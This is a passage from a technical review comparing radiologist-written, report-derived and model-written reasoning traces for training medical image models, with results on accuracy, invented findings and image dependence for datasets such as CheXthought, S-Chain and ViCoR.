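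## Radiologists' own reasoning as training data

Developers can ask radiologists, rather than a teacher model, to explain each scan. The explanation then comes from someone who can usually see the evidence. CheXthought, published in April 2026, contains 103,592 reasoning traces for 50,312 chest X-rays. The 501 contributors, from 71 countries, included qualified radiologists and trainees, and nearly every X-ray had two readers.

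The readers worked in a web-based image viewer. As they put their reasoning into words, they used the cursor to trace the regions they were looking at, and the viewer recorded its position. This produced 6.6 million points, or about 64 per trace, which CheXthought calls visual attention data. A form guided the reasoning by asking about image quality, the order in which the reader searched the image, any tubes or devices, the normal and abnormal findings, the reader's doubts and the conclusion. A panel of 20 senior radiologists reviewed the results.

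Radiologists often express doubt in their reasoning traces, unlike Kim, Luo and colleagues' model when it wrote with a full solution in view. About 61% of the radiologists' traces include wording such as "may" or "cannot exclude", and the share rises from 44% for good images to 84% for poor ones.

### What the readers knew

The readers began without the answer, but after about two minutes the viewer let them open the original radiology report in a side panel. The team chose this order because radiologists often form their own impression before they consult a colleague or an earlier report. Readers who had several X-rays of the same patient saw them in order and had already seen the reports on the earlier ones. The team also analysed how readers used clinical context, so at least some of them evidently had information about the patient.

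A CheXthought trace may therefore be partly answer-conditioned if the reader opened the report and changed anything afterwards. CheXthought doesn't separate these traces from the others.

The readers don't seem to have copied the reports. When a report mentioned fluid around the lungs, 82.5% of traces did too, compared with 55.4% for pneumothorax and 37.4% for pneumonia. Senior radiologists agreed with the reports less often (61.4%) than trainees did. These figures would be much higher if most readers had adopted the reports' conclusions, although a reader could still have used the report to settle a doubtful finding.

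### Radiologists and models compared blind

The team gave 300 of the X-rays, half of them normal, to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, and had each model fill in the same form. Three senior radiologists who had not contributed to CheXthought then scored the traces from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

| Quality | Radiologists | GPT-5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
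|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Support for the conclusion | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Absence of invented findings | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Correct location | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |

On the scale for invented findings, 5 means none, 4 means one minor finding, and 3 means one or two findings. Even the best model's score therefore corresponds to roughly one minor invented finding per trace. GPT-5.2 and Claude were worst at locating disease. Claude scored 4.07 for location on normal X-rays and 2.96 on abnormal ones, where a typical error is naming the wrong lung.

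The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, who could consult the report and whose traces had already passed a review. Their score for invented findings on abnormal X-rays was a perfect 5.00, which is surprising given how often readers of the same X-ray disagreed. The judges may have accepted any finding that a competent colleague could reasonably report. That standard would probably help the models as well, so it doesn't explain the gap.

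### One model trained in four ways

To test whether better traces produce a better model, the team fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open vision-language model, on the same X-rays with the same settings. One copy trained on the radiologists' traces, one on those traces plus the attention data, one on the original reports, and one on traces by GPT-5.2. The tests used 300 X-rays from each of two other collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, again half of them normal. A program searched each reply for the names of findings and compared them with the labels.

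The table gives accuracy in percent, then the score for absence of invented findings that three radiologists gave the students' traces.

| Training | All X-rays | Normal | Abnormal | Invented findings, NIH | Invented findings, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 76.3 | 4.3 | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.2's traces | 25.0 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 3.05 | 3.65 |
| Reports | 50.5 | 49.3 | 51.7 | not scored | not scored |
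| Radiologists' traces | 52.3 | 55.7 | 49.0 | 4.69 | 4.36 |
| Radiologists' traces and attention | 62.7 | 71.0 | 54.3 | 4.50 | 4.63 |

The students trained on radiologists' traces invented far fewer findings than the student trained on GPT-5.2's traces. This is the most direct evidence so far that the source of the training traces affects how often a medical image model invents evidence. The student trained on GPT-5.2's traces also did worse than GPT-5.2 itself, although GPT-5.2's score of 4.19 came from different X-rays. Jiang and colleagues' student also did worse than its teacher, in text.

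The results for accuracy are less clear. Training on radiologists' traces raised accuracy by only 1.8 points over training on plain reports, or 11 X-rays out of 600, and lowered it by 3 points on MIMIC. Adding the attention data gave 62 more correct answers, but 50 of those were on normal X-rays from MIMIC. The student without attention data had reported disease on about two thirds of the normal MIMIC X-rays, so most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms in one collection. MedGemma 1.5, which had none of this training, scored 58.5%, not significantly below the best student.

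The 25.0% score after training on GPT-5.2's traces is also strange, since the untrained model did better. The untrained model called nearly everything normal, which is enough to get half the test right. Training on GPT-5.2's traces made it report disease much more often, but it usually named the wrong disease or reported disease in a healthy patient. Some of the loss could come from wording that the program failed to recognize, but the radiologists who read the traces also rated them poorly.

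### GPT-5.2 apparently didn't have the answer

GPT-5.2 apparently wrote its traces without seeing the diagnosis, so the comparison doesn't directly test answer-conditioning. The team describes the traces as generated for the same images and mentions no label or report in the prompt. The radiologists, however, could open the report. They therefore apparently had more access to the answer than GPT-5.2 did, and their reasoning still made better training data, which is the opposite of the result that would implicate answer-conditioning.

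So the experiment can't show that traces written from known answers cause invented findings. If anything, it shows that a model can write harmful traces without seeing the answer. The team also don't mention discarding traces that reached the wrong diagnosis, so the student probably trained on many of GPT-5.2's mistakes. A teacher that had seen the report would have made fewer diagnostic mistakes, but might have invented more evidence for the diagnosis.

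Separating these effects would require training two more student models, one on traces that GPT-5.2 wrote with access to the report, and one on traces written without access to the answer and kept only if their conclusions were correct. The X-rays and reports needed for this already exist.

### Covering the evidence, or leaving out the X-ray

The team also tested whether models' explanations depended on the image, comparing the two students trained on radiologists' traces with the untrained Qwen model and MedGemma 1.5. The results don't include the students trained on reports and on GPT-5.2's traces, so they can't show whether who wrote the traces affects how much the explanations depend on the image.

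| Test (percent) | Traces and attention | Traces only | Untrained Qwen | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets an X-ray that isn't there | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Still reports a finding after its region is covered | 4 | 6 | 19.6 | 47.4 |
| Notices that the image is blurred | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Notices low resolution | 90 | 30 | 62 | 12 |
| Describes change correctly, X-rays in order | 95 | not tested | not tested | 59 |
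| The same, order reversed | 87 | not tested | not tested | 24 |
| The same, order random | 80 | not tested | not tested | 43 |

Every model failed the first test, describing findings every time it was asked to "interpret this CXR" with no X-ray attached. The commercial models in MIRAGE often did the same. Radiologists' traces could hardly have prevented this, because each accompanies a real X-ray and none shows a model how to decline, unlike the examples that Ahmed and colleagues added.

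The second test gave the best result for the human traces. The team put a black patch over the part of the X-ray where a finding would appear and checked whether the model still reported it. The students trained on radiologists' traces rarely did, at rates of 4% and 6%, a difference well within chance. But a black patch is easy to spot, and these students had learned to comment on poor images. Air also looks black on an X-ray, which may be why MedGemma reported a pneumothorax in 75% of the cases where the patch covered one. Many of the figures for single findings are exact tenths or sevenths, so the groups were probably small.

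The blur test has no control, because the results don't include how often each model called an unaltered X-ray poor. A model that called every image poor would score 100%. The test with reordered X-rays is harder to pass with a default answer, because a model that reports improvement, or worsening, whatever the images show will be wrong once the order changes. MedGemma's drop from 59% to 24% suggests that it often answered this way.

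### Attention data as a hint

Neither student seems to have relied on the parts of an X-ray that radiologists look at, even the one trained with attention data. The team tested this with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image influenced a model's output. The correlation between the model's map and the radiologists' was 0.083 for the student trained on traces alone and −0.004 for the one that also had the attention data. Grad-CAM is only an approximate guide, but these results leave it unclear why the attention data helped.

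The data also had an effect without any training. The team divided the lung fields into 16 zones and sorted the radiologists' search paths into three types. Broad paths covered 11.7 zones on average, central ones 10.0 and narrow ones 6.4. The team then described paths of each type in prompts to Qwen and MedGemma 1.5, neither of which had been trained on the data, and used paths through random points as a control.

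Narrow paths worked best overall. On abnormal X-rays where the models had at first found nothing correct, a narrow path led Qwen to find disease in 70% of cases and MedGemma in 76%, compared with 12% and 41% for random points. On normal X-rays where the models had invented disease, a narrow path led Qwen to withdraw it in 83% of cases and MedGemma in 93%, compared with 21% and 14% for random points.

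The hints also added false findings to X-rays that the models had read correctly or partly correctly. For MedGemma, the net change in invented findings per X-ray with narrow paths was

(88 × −1.2 + 72 × −2.0 + 62 × 1.1 + 78 × 0.5) / 300 = −0.47,

where the four terms cover abnormal X-rays it had got wholly wrong, normal ones it had got wrong, abnormal ones it had got partly right and normal ones it had got right. Random points gave an increase of 0.10. The hints were therefore clearly useful on balance, though a hospital can't know in advance which of the four groups an X-ray belongs to.

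The radiologists with narrow paths agreed with the original reports least often, at 68.3% compared with 78.2% for those with broad paths. A narrow path may help a model for a different reason, by showing where to look. If the path came from someone who had already read the same X-ray, it also reveals part of that person's conclusion. It would therefore be of little use for a scan that no radiologist had read yet.

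### Doctors' steps for brain scans

S-Chain, from October 2025, is a set of brain MRI slices that three doctors annotated with boxes, descriptions, grades for brain shrinkage and dementia stages. For comparison, Le-Duc and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the correct stage in its prompt and had it produce its own boxes and explanations.

They trained several models on each kind of trace. Training on the doctors' traces gave accuracy 4 to 5 points higher than training on GPT-4.1's, and 2.9 to 13.5 points higher than training on the answers alone. The doctors' traces made a larger difference to the boxes. The boxes drawn by ExGra-Med, a medical model, had an average overlap of 25.3% with the doctors' boxes after training on the doctors' traces, compared with 4.3% after training on GPT-4.1's.

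GPT-4.1's boxes were often misplaced or missing, and some of its descriptions were invented. Its description of one scan included an "extra-axial lesion in the left frontal region with mass effect", meaning a growth outside the brain tissue that presses on it. The doctors had found no shrinkage and only a slightly widened fissure.

The prompts are more likely than the correct answer to have suggested that growth, because a growth of this kind is not a typical sign of dementia. The first prompt gave GPT-4.1 the dementia stage and told it to "recognize the disease area". The second gave it back its own box and asked about the features of "this lesion". But 5,190 of the images are labeled "non-dementia" and may have no disease area. A model that reads MRI poorly will tend to describe a lesion when it has just been told that there is one in a certain place.

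S-Chain compares doctors' traces with traces GPT-4.1 wrote when given the answer. Like the training pipelines discussed earlier, it has no traces the same model wrote without the answer. The 4 to 5 point difference could therefore come from doctors reading the images more accurately, the leading prompts, answer-conditioning, or all three.

The test set also comes from only nine patients. Its 1,542 images average 171 per patient, so changing a model's answers for one patient can raise or lower its score by 11 points. A difference of 4 or 5 points is therefore weak evidence, although it was in the same direction for several models.

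### Descriptions that give away the diagnosis

Le-Duc and colleagues varied the boxes in ExGra-Med's training to see how much they mattered.

| What ExGra-Med trained on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 49.4 |
| Doctors' descriptions and grades, no boxes | 44.4 |
| The same, with boxes from other images | 55.4 |
| The same, with the correct boxes | 60.4 |
| The same, with a penalty for ignoring the box | 62.5 |

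They take the drop from 60.4% to 55.4% as a sign that accurate boxes matter. But the wrong boxes, which came from other images, still gave 11 points more than no boxes at all. Such boxes can't provide much information about the image in question, so over half of the benefit must come from something other than their accuracy, perhaps the format. Training on the doctors' descriptions without boxes gave worse results than training on bare answers, so expert reasoning evidently doesn't always produce a better student model.

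The penalty in the last row ties the description to the image. Let c be the average of the model's internal representations of the words in its description, and compare it with the visual tokens v by cosine similarity, which is higher for lists of numbers that point the same way:

penalty = max(0, m + average cos(c, v outside the box) − average cos(c, v inside the box)).

With a margin m of 0.4, a description whose similarity is 0.5 to the tokens inside the box and 0.3 to those outside has a penalty of 0.2. The penalty falls to zero once the difference between the two similarities reaches 0.4. A second term separates the descriptions of different stages from one another. Together the two terms added 2.1 points, but with only nine patients, a gain that small is weak evidence that they help.

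In a further test, Le-Duc and colleagues gave the model some of the doctors' steps and had it complete the rest. Providing the correct boxes raised accuracy by about 2 points, and adding the correct descriptions brought it to 99%. They conclude that the diagnosis becomes almost trivial once the reasoning is right.

A less encouraging explanation is that the descriptions and labels depend on each other. The original collection, OASIS, rates dementia by a patient's memory and daily functioning, and brain shrinkage predicts those ratings only roughly, so an independent description of a few slices shouldn't reveal the stage 99% of the time. Le-Duc and colleagues don't say whether the doctors knew the rating when they wrote. If they did, the experts' traces are answer-conditioned too. Alternatively, the doctors may have set the labels from what they saw, since some patients have different labels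 on different slices. The label would then sum up the description, and predicting it wouldn't test diagnosis.

### What a doctor's trace costs

Of the 2,100 hours of expert labour behind S-Chain, linguists spent about 1,500 checking translations into 15 languages. Doctors spent an estimated 600 hours, or three minutes per image. That doesn't match the stated rate of five minutes per slice, at which 12,000 images would take 1,000 hours, or 3,000 if all three doctors annotated every image. Le-Duc and colleagues put the total at "over 700 hours" on the project's website.

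At five minutes per reading, which is still a useful rough figure, reading each Indian X-ray in MedGemma 1.5's training data once would take about 50,000 hours, half the estimate from the total that includes translations. CheXthought doesn't give a time per trace. The report became available after two minutes, and if each trace took only that long, the collection needed about 3,450 hours, or about seven hours from each contributor. Spreading the work over 501 people made it feasible, but most companies would have to pay for that time.

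Such collections also cover only a small part of medicine. CheXthought has only chest X-rays, and S-Chain covers one disease in 64 patients. By contrast, the teacher-written traces in MedChain cover ten types of imaging.

### Cursors, eyes and disagreement

A cursor shows where a radiologist chose to point, which may differ from where they looked. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) describes two older collections, EGD and REFLACX, that tracked radiologists' eyes while recording their speech. Both are much smaller, with five radiologists and 2,616 X-rays in REFLACX and one radiologist and 1,083 X-rays in EGD.

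Eye movements are faster and less deliberate than cursor movements, so researchers have to work out which glance belongs to which statement. The method in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) takes the points where the eye rested during each spoken description, blurs each point into a spot, and groups spots that lie close together. The groups form a short video of where attention moved, which the model trains on. Cursor tracking avoids most of this work because the radiologist points on purpose. But a radiologist may notice a nodule at a glance and trace it with the cursor several seconds later, after deciding what it is.

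Readers also disagree about what the X-ray shows. The CheXthought team measured this with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If readers agree on 95% of X-rays and would agree on 90% by chance, κ is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. The readers' actual κ was 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.90 for fluid around the lungs, but only 0.30 for pneumonia. A student model may therefore get one trace that describes pneumonia and another that rules it out for the same X-ray. Training on both could lead the model to treat the case as doubtful, or just to choose between two confident explanations.

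The team trained a version of their model to predict such disagreement from the image. It predicted an average rate of 36.0%, compared with a true rate of 31.8%. A close average doesn't show that the model can tell hard X-rays from easy ones, since a constant guess of 36% would match the true average equally well. S-Chain removes disagreement by dropping any annotation that fewer than two of the three doctors supported, so its reported "100% inter-annotator agreement" follows from that rule.

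A radiologist's trace can describe the image correctly and still misdescribe how the radiologist reached the diagnosis. Experienced readers often recognize a disease before they can list the signs, and on CheXthought's form they justify their final findings by "linking back to visual evidence". They may list findings they didn't use to reach the diagnosis, and other radiologists who rate the trace can't tell which ones those are. A fairer test would be to edit a finding out of the X-ray and show it to the same reader again, as Xiong and colleagues did with models.

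## Reasoning taken from clinical reports and scientific papers

Hospitals hold large numbers of scan descriptions written by people who examined the images. A radiology report usually has a findings section, which lists what the radiologist saw, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. Journal articles also describe the images they print. Developers can build reasoning traces from this text, which should cost far less than recording new reasoning as the CheXthought team did. They usually still give the teacher model the correct answer, but they also give it a person's observations, so it has to invent less.

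### Findings as steps, impressions as answers

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, took their questions and answers from the impressions of chest X-ray reports and their reasoning steps from the findings. OpenAI's GPT-4o was given the question, the answer and the report, and planned which observations would lead to the answer. It then looked up each observation in the report and joined the results into a continuous argument. If the report didn't mention an observation, GPT-4o filled in "normal" or "no disease", on the assumption that radiologists don't leave out abnormalities.

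GPT-4o also checked the traces against the reports:

factuality = observations that match the report / all observations in the trace.

A normal observation that the report omits counts as a match. Suppose a trace contains five observations: two from the report, two normal ones the report omits, and a nodule the report omits. Four of the five match, so its factuality is 0.8. The traces averaged 0.82, so GPT-4o added unsupported statements even with the report in its prompt. Fan and colleagues discarded every trace that scored below 1.

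This filter doesn't test whether the observations support the answer. In one published example, the trace lists a support device as the only finding, with no enlargement of the heart or of the space between the lungs, and no shadow or fluid in the lungs. Its final answer is nevertheless the option that includes the device and all four of the absent findings. The report and the label evidently disagreed, and GPT-4o took its steps from the report and its conclusion from the label.

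The student, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 59,000 traces and 1.2 million questions with answers only. Reinforcement learning followed. For questions with a report, the reward was

reward = correct format + correct answer + factuality,

where each term is at most 1. A right answer that cites a nonexistent nodule therefore earns less than one whose observations all match the report. The reward in MedVLThinker made no such distinction.

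The student's factuality averaged 0.70 over five kinds of question, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o working from the images. About 30% of the student's observations still had no support in the report. Fan and colleagues also combined factuality with two measures of how well the steps match the reference trace. Reinforcement learning on answers alone gave a combined score of 0.343, about the same as the untrained model's 0.349. The full training gave 0.525, but leaving factuality out of the reward lowered this only to 0.512, so most of the improvement must have come from the other parts of the training.

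### Reports rewritten as spoken reasoning

NVIDIA's researchers wanted reasoning traces that sound like a radiologist thinking aloud. For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists recorded themselves talking through 100 X-rays, for 7 to 12 minutes each. A language model then rewrote about 100,000 hospital reports in the style of these recordings. The researchers prompted it to go through the chest region by region and to comment on what was absent as well as what was present.

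One of the original reports describes, in five sentences of findings, a small pneumothorax on the right, a chest tube, a little fluid, an enlarged heart and a clear left lung. The rewritten version adds that the main airways are open, the bones show no fractures and there is no free air under the diaphragm. These additions are true of most patients, but nothing in the report supports them. The rewrite also places the pneumothorax in the lower lobe, although the report gave only the side. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that the longer text can add speculation, but they expect the volume and variety of the examples to outweigh it.

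They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on these traces and then rewarded it for listing the right abnormalities. The model soon learned to stop describing normal structures once its list was correct, which suggests that it didn't need those descriptions to reach its answer. To keep them, the researchers added a penalty for replies under 400 tokens:

penalty = min(0, (length − 400) / 400).

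A reply with a perfect list but only 200 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The penalty makes the model write more, but no part of the reward measures whether the extra sentences are true.

On 518 X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from a different hospital, the average F1 score over 14 categories rose from 33.0 to 49.7 with the rewritten reports and to 60.0 with reinforcement learning. The F1 score covers only the final list. Two radiologists tried the model on ten cases and rated it about 4.7 out of 5 for avoiding unsupported statements. With its help they reported abnormal cases in about 2.5 minutes instead of 5.5, though by then they had already worked on each case twice.

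In another case the model reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. Reports often mention the condition and its treatment together, as the report above does, much as they link pneumonia with air bronchograms. Myronenko and colleagues attribute the error to this pairing. They also argue that a reader who sees the stated evidence can dismiss the conclusion. That is true here, because a drain is clearly weak evidence, but the conclusion would be harder to dismiss if the model had invented a sign that does indicate the disease.

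### Drafting, refining and verifying

In *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) present a collection of about 450,000 examples. Only 196,000 have reasoning traces based on figures in biomedical papers, their captions and the passages that discuss them. The rest are questions from existing datasets, with traces written by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

For the paper-based examples, GPT-5-mini first wrote a question meant to be unanswerable without the figure. A medical model called OctoMed then drafted the reasoning trace from the image, the source text, the question and the correct answer. It was prompted to separate what the image shows from what that means clinically.

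GPT-5-mini refined the draft, removing claims that neither the image nor the text supported. It was instructed not to mention the source text or reveal that it had been given the answer. In the last stage, the larger GPT-5 reviewed the result and had to reject any trace that contained an unsupported claim, failed to explain how the evidence leads to the answer, or consisted mostly of general background. The second criterion should catch contradictions like the one in ChestX-Reasoner's trace.

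But the source text alone can count as support. If a caption mentions a feature too small to see in the printed figure, the trace can describe it as a visual observation and pass all three stages. The ban on citing the text then hides where the observation came from.

A specialist in internal medicine reviewed 100 examples and judged the reasoning faithful to the image's context in all of them. Finding no faults in 100 examples is still compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 3%. The specialist also judged faithfulness to the context, which doesn't establish that every stated finding was visible in the image.

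Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the collection. The table shows percent accuracy on their own benchmark, which comes from the same kind of papers, and average accuracy on six other medical tests.

| Training | Own benchmark | Six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Examples from existing datasets only | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| All examples | 77.4 | 55.7 |
| All examples, then reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 57.0 |

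Adding the paper-based examples raised accuracy by 29 points on the researchers' own benchmark and by 1.5 points elsewhere. Much of the 29-point gain may come from the model learning how that benchmark's questions work. The added examples also included new images and questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of basing the reasoning traces on source text.

The benchmark also scores the reasoning, using a checklist of claims from a reference trace. For each type of claim,

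score = share of claims addressed × share of those stated correctly.

Training raised the share of expected visual findings that the model mentioned from 45.1% to 74.3%, and the share of those it described correctly from 76.0% to 87.8%. GPT-5-mini mentioned fewer of the expected findings (67.9%) but described them correctly slightly more often (91.1%). The score doesn't penalise invented findings that aren't on the checklist, so it favours models that mention many findings.

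With blank images, the trained model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 58.9%. Its score for visual claims fell by 40.6%, from 65.2 to about 39, which was still the highest of the five models tested. Some of its claims about blank images are harmless, because a question may state the type of scan or the organ. Even so, the model kept well over half of its usual score for describing images when given blank ones. The test didn't include the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training on the traces made this better or worse.

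### What the writer knew

Radiologists often compare a scan with earlier ones and usually know why the doctor ordered it. A case report may also draw on laboratory results, a biopsy and other imaging. If K stands for everything the writer knew beyond the image, the text comes from P(R | I, Q, K), while the student must write from P(R | I, Q). As with air bronchograms, if radiologists describe 40% of similar-looking shadows as unchanged, the student will learn to call them unchanged 40% of the time, even though it has no earlier scan to compare.

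ChestX-Reasoner's training text has this problem. In two traces for questions with only one X-ray, one compares the lung "with prior images" and calls the condition chronic, and the other describes a breathing tube as unchanged. The trained model uses similar language when asked what a chest X-ray shows, citing "persistent bibasilar opacities", which means shadows at the bases of both lungs that were there before. A doctor who reads "persistent" may assume that someone has compared scans and that the shadows are less urgent. The factuality reward can't discourage such words, because it checks them against a report whose writer may have had the earlier scan.

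The same thing can happen with the number of views. Luo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning*, trained a model on front and side X-rays that shared a single report. In one example, the model apparently receives one image but writes that "frontal and lateral views of the chest were obtained." The radiologist's report on that case calls the outline of the heart "stable", which a single image can't show. Luo and colleagues measured report quality by word overlap with such reports, so a model that also wrote "stable" would have scored higher. These individual examples don't show how common such statements are.

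One remedy is to delete the statements, as NVIDIA did when it prompted the rewriting model to remove all references to earlier examinations and not to mention side views. That stops the student from learning to write "unchanged", but a finding that the radiologist could see only in the side view stays in the trace. The student has only the front view, shrunk to less than 476 by 476 pixels. Myronenko and colleagues also note that radiologists use symptoms such as fever or cough to choose between diagnoses, and that their model was trained without this information.

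The other remedy is to give the student the information the writer had. ChestX-Reasoner's questions about change over time come with both X-rays, and 17.3% of OpenMedReason's paper-based questions include some of the patient's history. This keeps useful reasoning that deletion would lose, but it only works if the missing information is still available. One of OpenMedReason's sample questions describes a patient who has a repeat CT after ten months of antibiotics and asks what to do about the drug. The answer may well depend on the earlier CT.

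### X-ray reasoning drawn from CT

In *Citrus-V* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), part of the text describes a different kind of scan. The researchers, from the Chinese company JD Health, computed artificial X-rays from three-dimensional CT scans and based the reasoning on the CT reports. The computation follows the physics of a real X-ray. A beam that starts with intensity I₀ and passes through tissues of thickness d₁, d₂, … reaches the detector with intensity

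I = I₀ × exp(−(μ₁d₁ + μ₂d₂ + …)),

where μ measures how strongly each tissue absorbs the beam. Only the sum affects the result. A dense patch at the front of the lung and an identical one behind it darken the beam equally, so one X-ray can't distinguish them, although CT can.

The method gives very accurate locations. Software outlines the organs on the CT, and the same projection turns the outlines into boxes on the X-ray. GPT-5 then writes a reasoning trace that refers to the boxes one by one. Even a structure hidden behind another gets an exact box, so the student model also learns to give precise locations for structures that aren't visible on the X-ray.

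Before this step, a language model rewrites the CT report to remove details that ordinary X-rays don't show, such as the finest airways and vessels. Yet Wang, Zhao and colleagues also defend the CT text because it records findings that can't be seen on an X-ray. They give the example of tuberculosis, which CT can distinguish from bacterial pneumonia even when the two look nearly identical on an X-ray. They argue that training on the CT diagnosis forces the model to learn subtle X-ray patterns, and that it reduces hallucination by tying the text to a verifiable source.

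Whether this works depends on how much of the difference survives in the X-ray. Suppose that 100 X-rays could show either disease, and CT identifies tuberculosis in 30. If the X-rays contain no further clue, a student trained on the CT diagnoses will report tuberculosis in about 30 of them, more or less at random, and 21 of those reports will be false. Now suppose that half the X-rays have a faint sign, and that tuberculosis is present in 55% of those and 5% of the rest. A student that learns the sign will make about 15 false reports:

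50 × 0.55 × 0.45 + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 14.75.

CT text can therefore teach a student something real and reduce its errors. But a radiologist who saw only the X-ray might write that it could show either disease. A student trained on that sentence would make no false claim in any of the 100 cases, but it would be less useful in those where the faint sign is present.

Citrus-V's experiments don't settle the matter. Its ablations vary the training stages and the text-only reasoning data, but not the source of the X-ray traces, and they don't count hallucinations. On generated chest X-ray reports, the smaller Citrus-V model scored 51.1 on RaTE, which compares medical terms with those in the radiologist's report, and MedGemma 4B scored 51.2. The larger Citrus-V model scored 52.5, but it had trained on millions of other examples, including ordinary X-ray reports. A direct test would train two student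 models on the same artificial X-rays, one with the CT text and the other with a radiologist's reading of the X-ray alone, and count each model's false statements about new patients.

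## Filtering training examples and checking findings against the image

Better source text doesn't help with the large sets of model-written traces that already exist. Developers can still select or give more weight to the examples that require the image, or check each statement against the image after a model has written it.

### Choosing examples that need the image

Before training, *ViCoR* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each example depends on its image. It computes the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how training on the example would change the model, once with the real image and once with an average of all the images in the training set. If the two gradients are nearly the same, the model can learn the answer from the text alone.

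Let s be the gradient with the average image, and r the difference between the two gradients. Apart from some limits on extreme values, the score is

score = |r| × log(1 + |s| / |r|) × (1 − cos(r, s)),

where |r| is the length of r, and cos(r, s) is 1 when r and s point the same way. The score is high when the image changes the gradient a lot, especially if it pulls the model away from what the text alone would teach.

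Suppose a model has only two parameters. For a question whose answer can almost be guessed from its wording, the gradient might be (3, 4) with the real image and (3, 3) with the average image. Then r is (0, 1) and the score is about 0.5. For a question that needs the image, the gradients might be (−1, 4) and (3, 0), so r is (−4, 4) and the score is about 4.1. ViCoR then adjusts the scores to favour short answers in standard clinical terms, avoids near-duplicates, and keeps a fifth of the examples.

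If an example includes a reasoning trace, the trace comes before the answer in both calculations. A trace containing "the air bronchograms indicate pneumonia" makes the answer predictable with either image, so the example gets a low score. ViCoR may discard many answer-conditioned traces that reveal the diagnosis this way. It may also discard a radiologist's accurate trace that makes the diagnosis obvious, because the score doesn't measure whether the stated findings are true.

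The table shows average accuracy on four medical benchmarks, in percent, for two models with about four billion parameters each.

| Training set | Qwen3-VL, all data | Qwen3-VL, random fifth | Qwen3-VL, ViCoR's fifth | InternVL3.5, all data | InternVL3.5, random fifth | InternVL3.5, ViCoR's fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMeX-ThinkVG | 62.3 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| S-Chain | 62.5 | 50.4 | 63.1 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 59.1 |
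| CXR-CounterFact | 61.6 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 52.6 | 63.5 |

Training on ViCoR's selection beat training on the full data in all six comparisons, but some of the gains may be due to chance. One part of the method discards examples for which r is almost zero. These examples would score close to zero anyway, and halving or doubling the cut-off changed less than 1% of the selection, so removing the cut-off should make almost no difference. Yet removing it lowered Qwen3-VL's average on GEMeX-ThinkVG by 3.2 points, which is as large as ViCoR's lead over the full data there.

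There is better evidence that the selected examples made the model use images more. On 2,000 questions, a blank image lowered the accuracy of the ViCoR-trained model by 48.9 points, compared with at most 34.4 for models trained on other selections or on all the data. A wrong image lowered it by 30.7 points, compared with at most 21.6 for the other models. Some of the 48.9-point drop could come from unusable answers. If the model started near its benchmark average of 65%, it would have scored about 17% with blank images, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

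Gan and colleagues also covered parts of the image in 362 questions that every model had answered correctly. Covering the region annotators marked as evidence lowered the ViCoR-trained model's accuracy by 26.3 points, and covering a region of the same size elsewhere lowered it by 16.9. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.2 to 9.6 points. The other models showed no clear difference between the two regions.

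ViCoR's score is only a rough guide to which individual examples need the image. To check it, Gan and colleagues measured how much the untrained model's probability of the correct answer fell when they removed or swapped the image. They compared examples from the top 30% on this measure with examples from the bottom 30%. ViCoR ranked the more image-dependent example higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

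### Similar images with different answers

In their follow-up to *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar and colleagues based the bonus for changed answers on pairs of similar images. For each training image, they searched for the most similar image with a different recorded answer, known as a hard negative. This gave 5,778 pairs with an average similarity of 0.967 out of 1. The reward was

reward = correct + 0.5 × changed,

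where "correct" is 1 if the answer to the real image is right, "changed" is 1 if the hard negative gets a different answer, and each is otherwise 0. A model that gives the right answer and then changes it earns 1.5. One that gives the same right answer to both images earns 1, and one that changes from one wrong answer to another earns 0.5.

The method assumes that the answer should change, but the search doesn't guarantee this because it compares the answers recorded for the two images, which may belong to different questions. For example, if the question is whether an X-ray shows pneumonia and the answer is yes, the hard negative could be an X-ray that also shows pneumonia but is recorded with "no" because its question was about a fracture. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00, which suggests that the same picture may have appeared with two different questions. In such cases, the reward encourages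 the model to change a correct answer.

The new model was more accurate than its base, but its answers changed less when the researchers scrambled the image. It also scored 50.8% with no image at all, up from 34.5% for the base model. Zafar and colleagues report that the "visual hallucination rate" fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. This is the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image and right with the scrambled one, so it doesn't count invented findings. The share that a model gets right with the real image and wrong with the scrambled one also fell, from 26.8% to 22.5%. The model gives short answers without a reasoning trace, so the experiment can't show whether hard negatives make explanations more truthful.

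### Giving more weight to words that depend on the image

Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Med-OPD*, have the student model write its own reasoning during training. A larger teacher model reads the student's text and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the gap between the two models:

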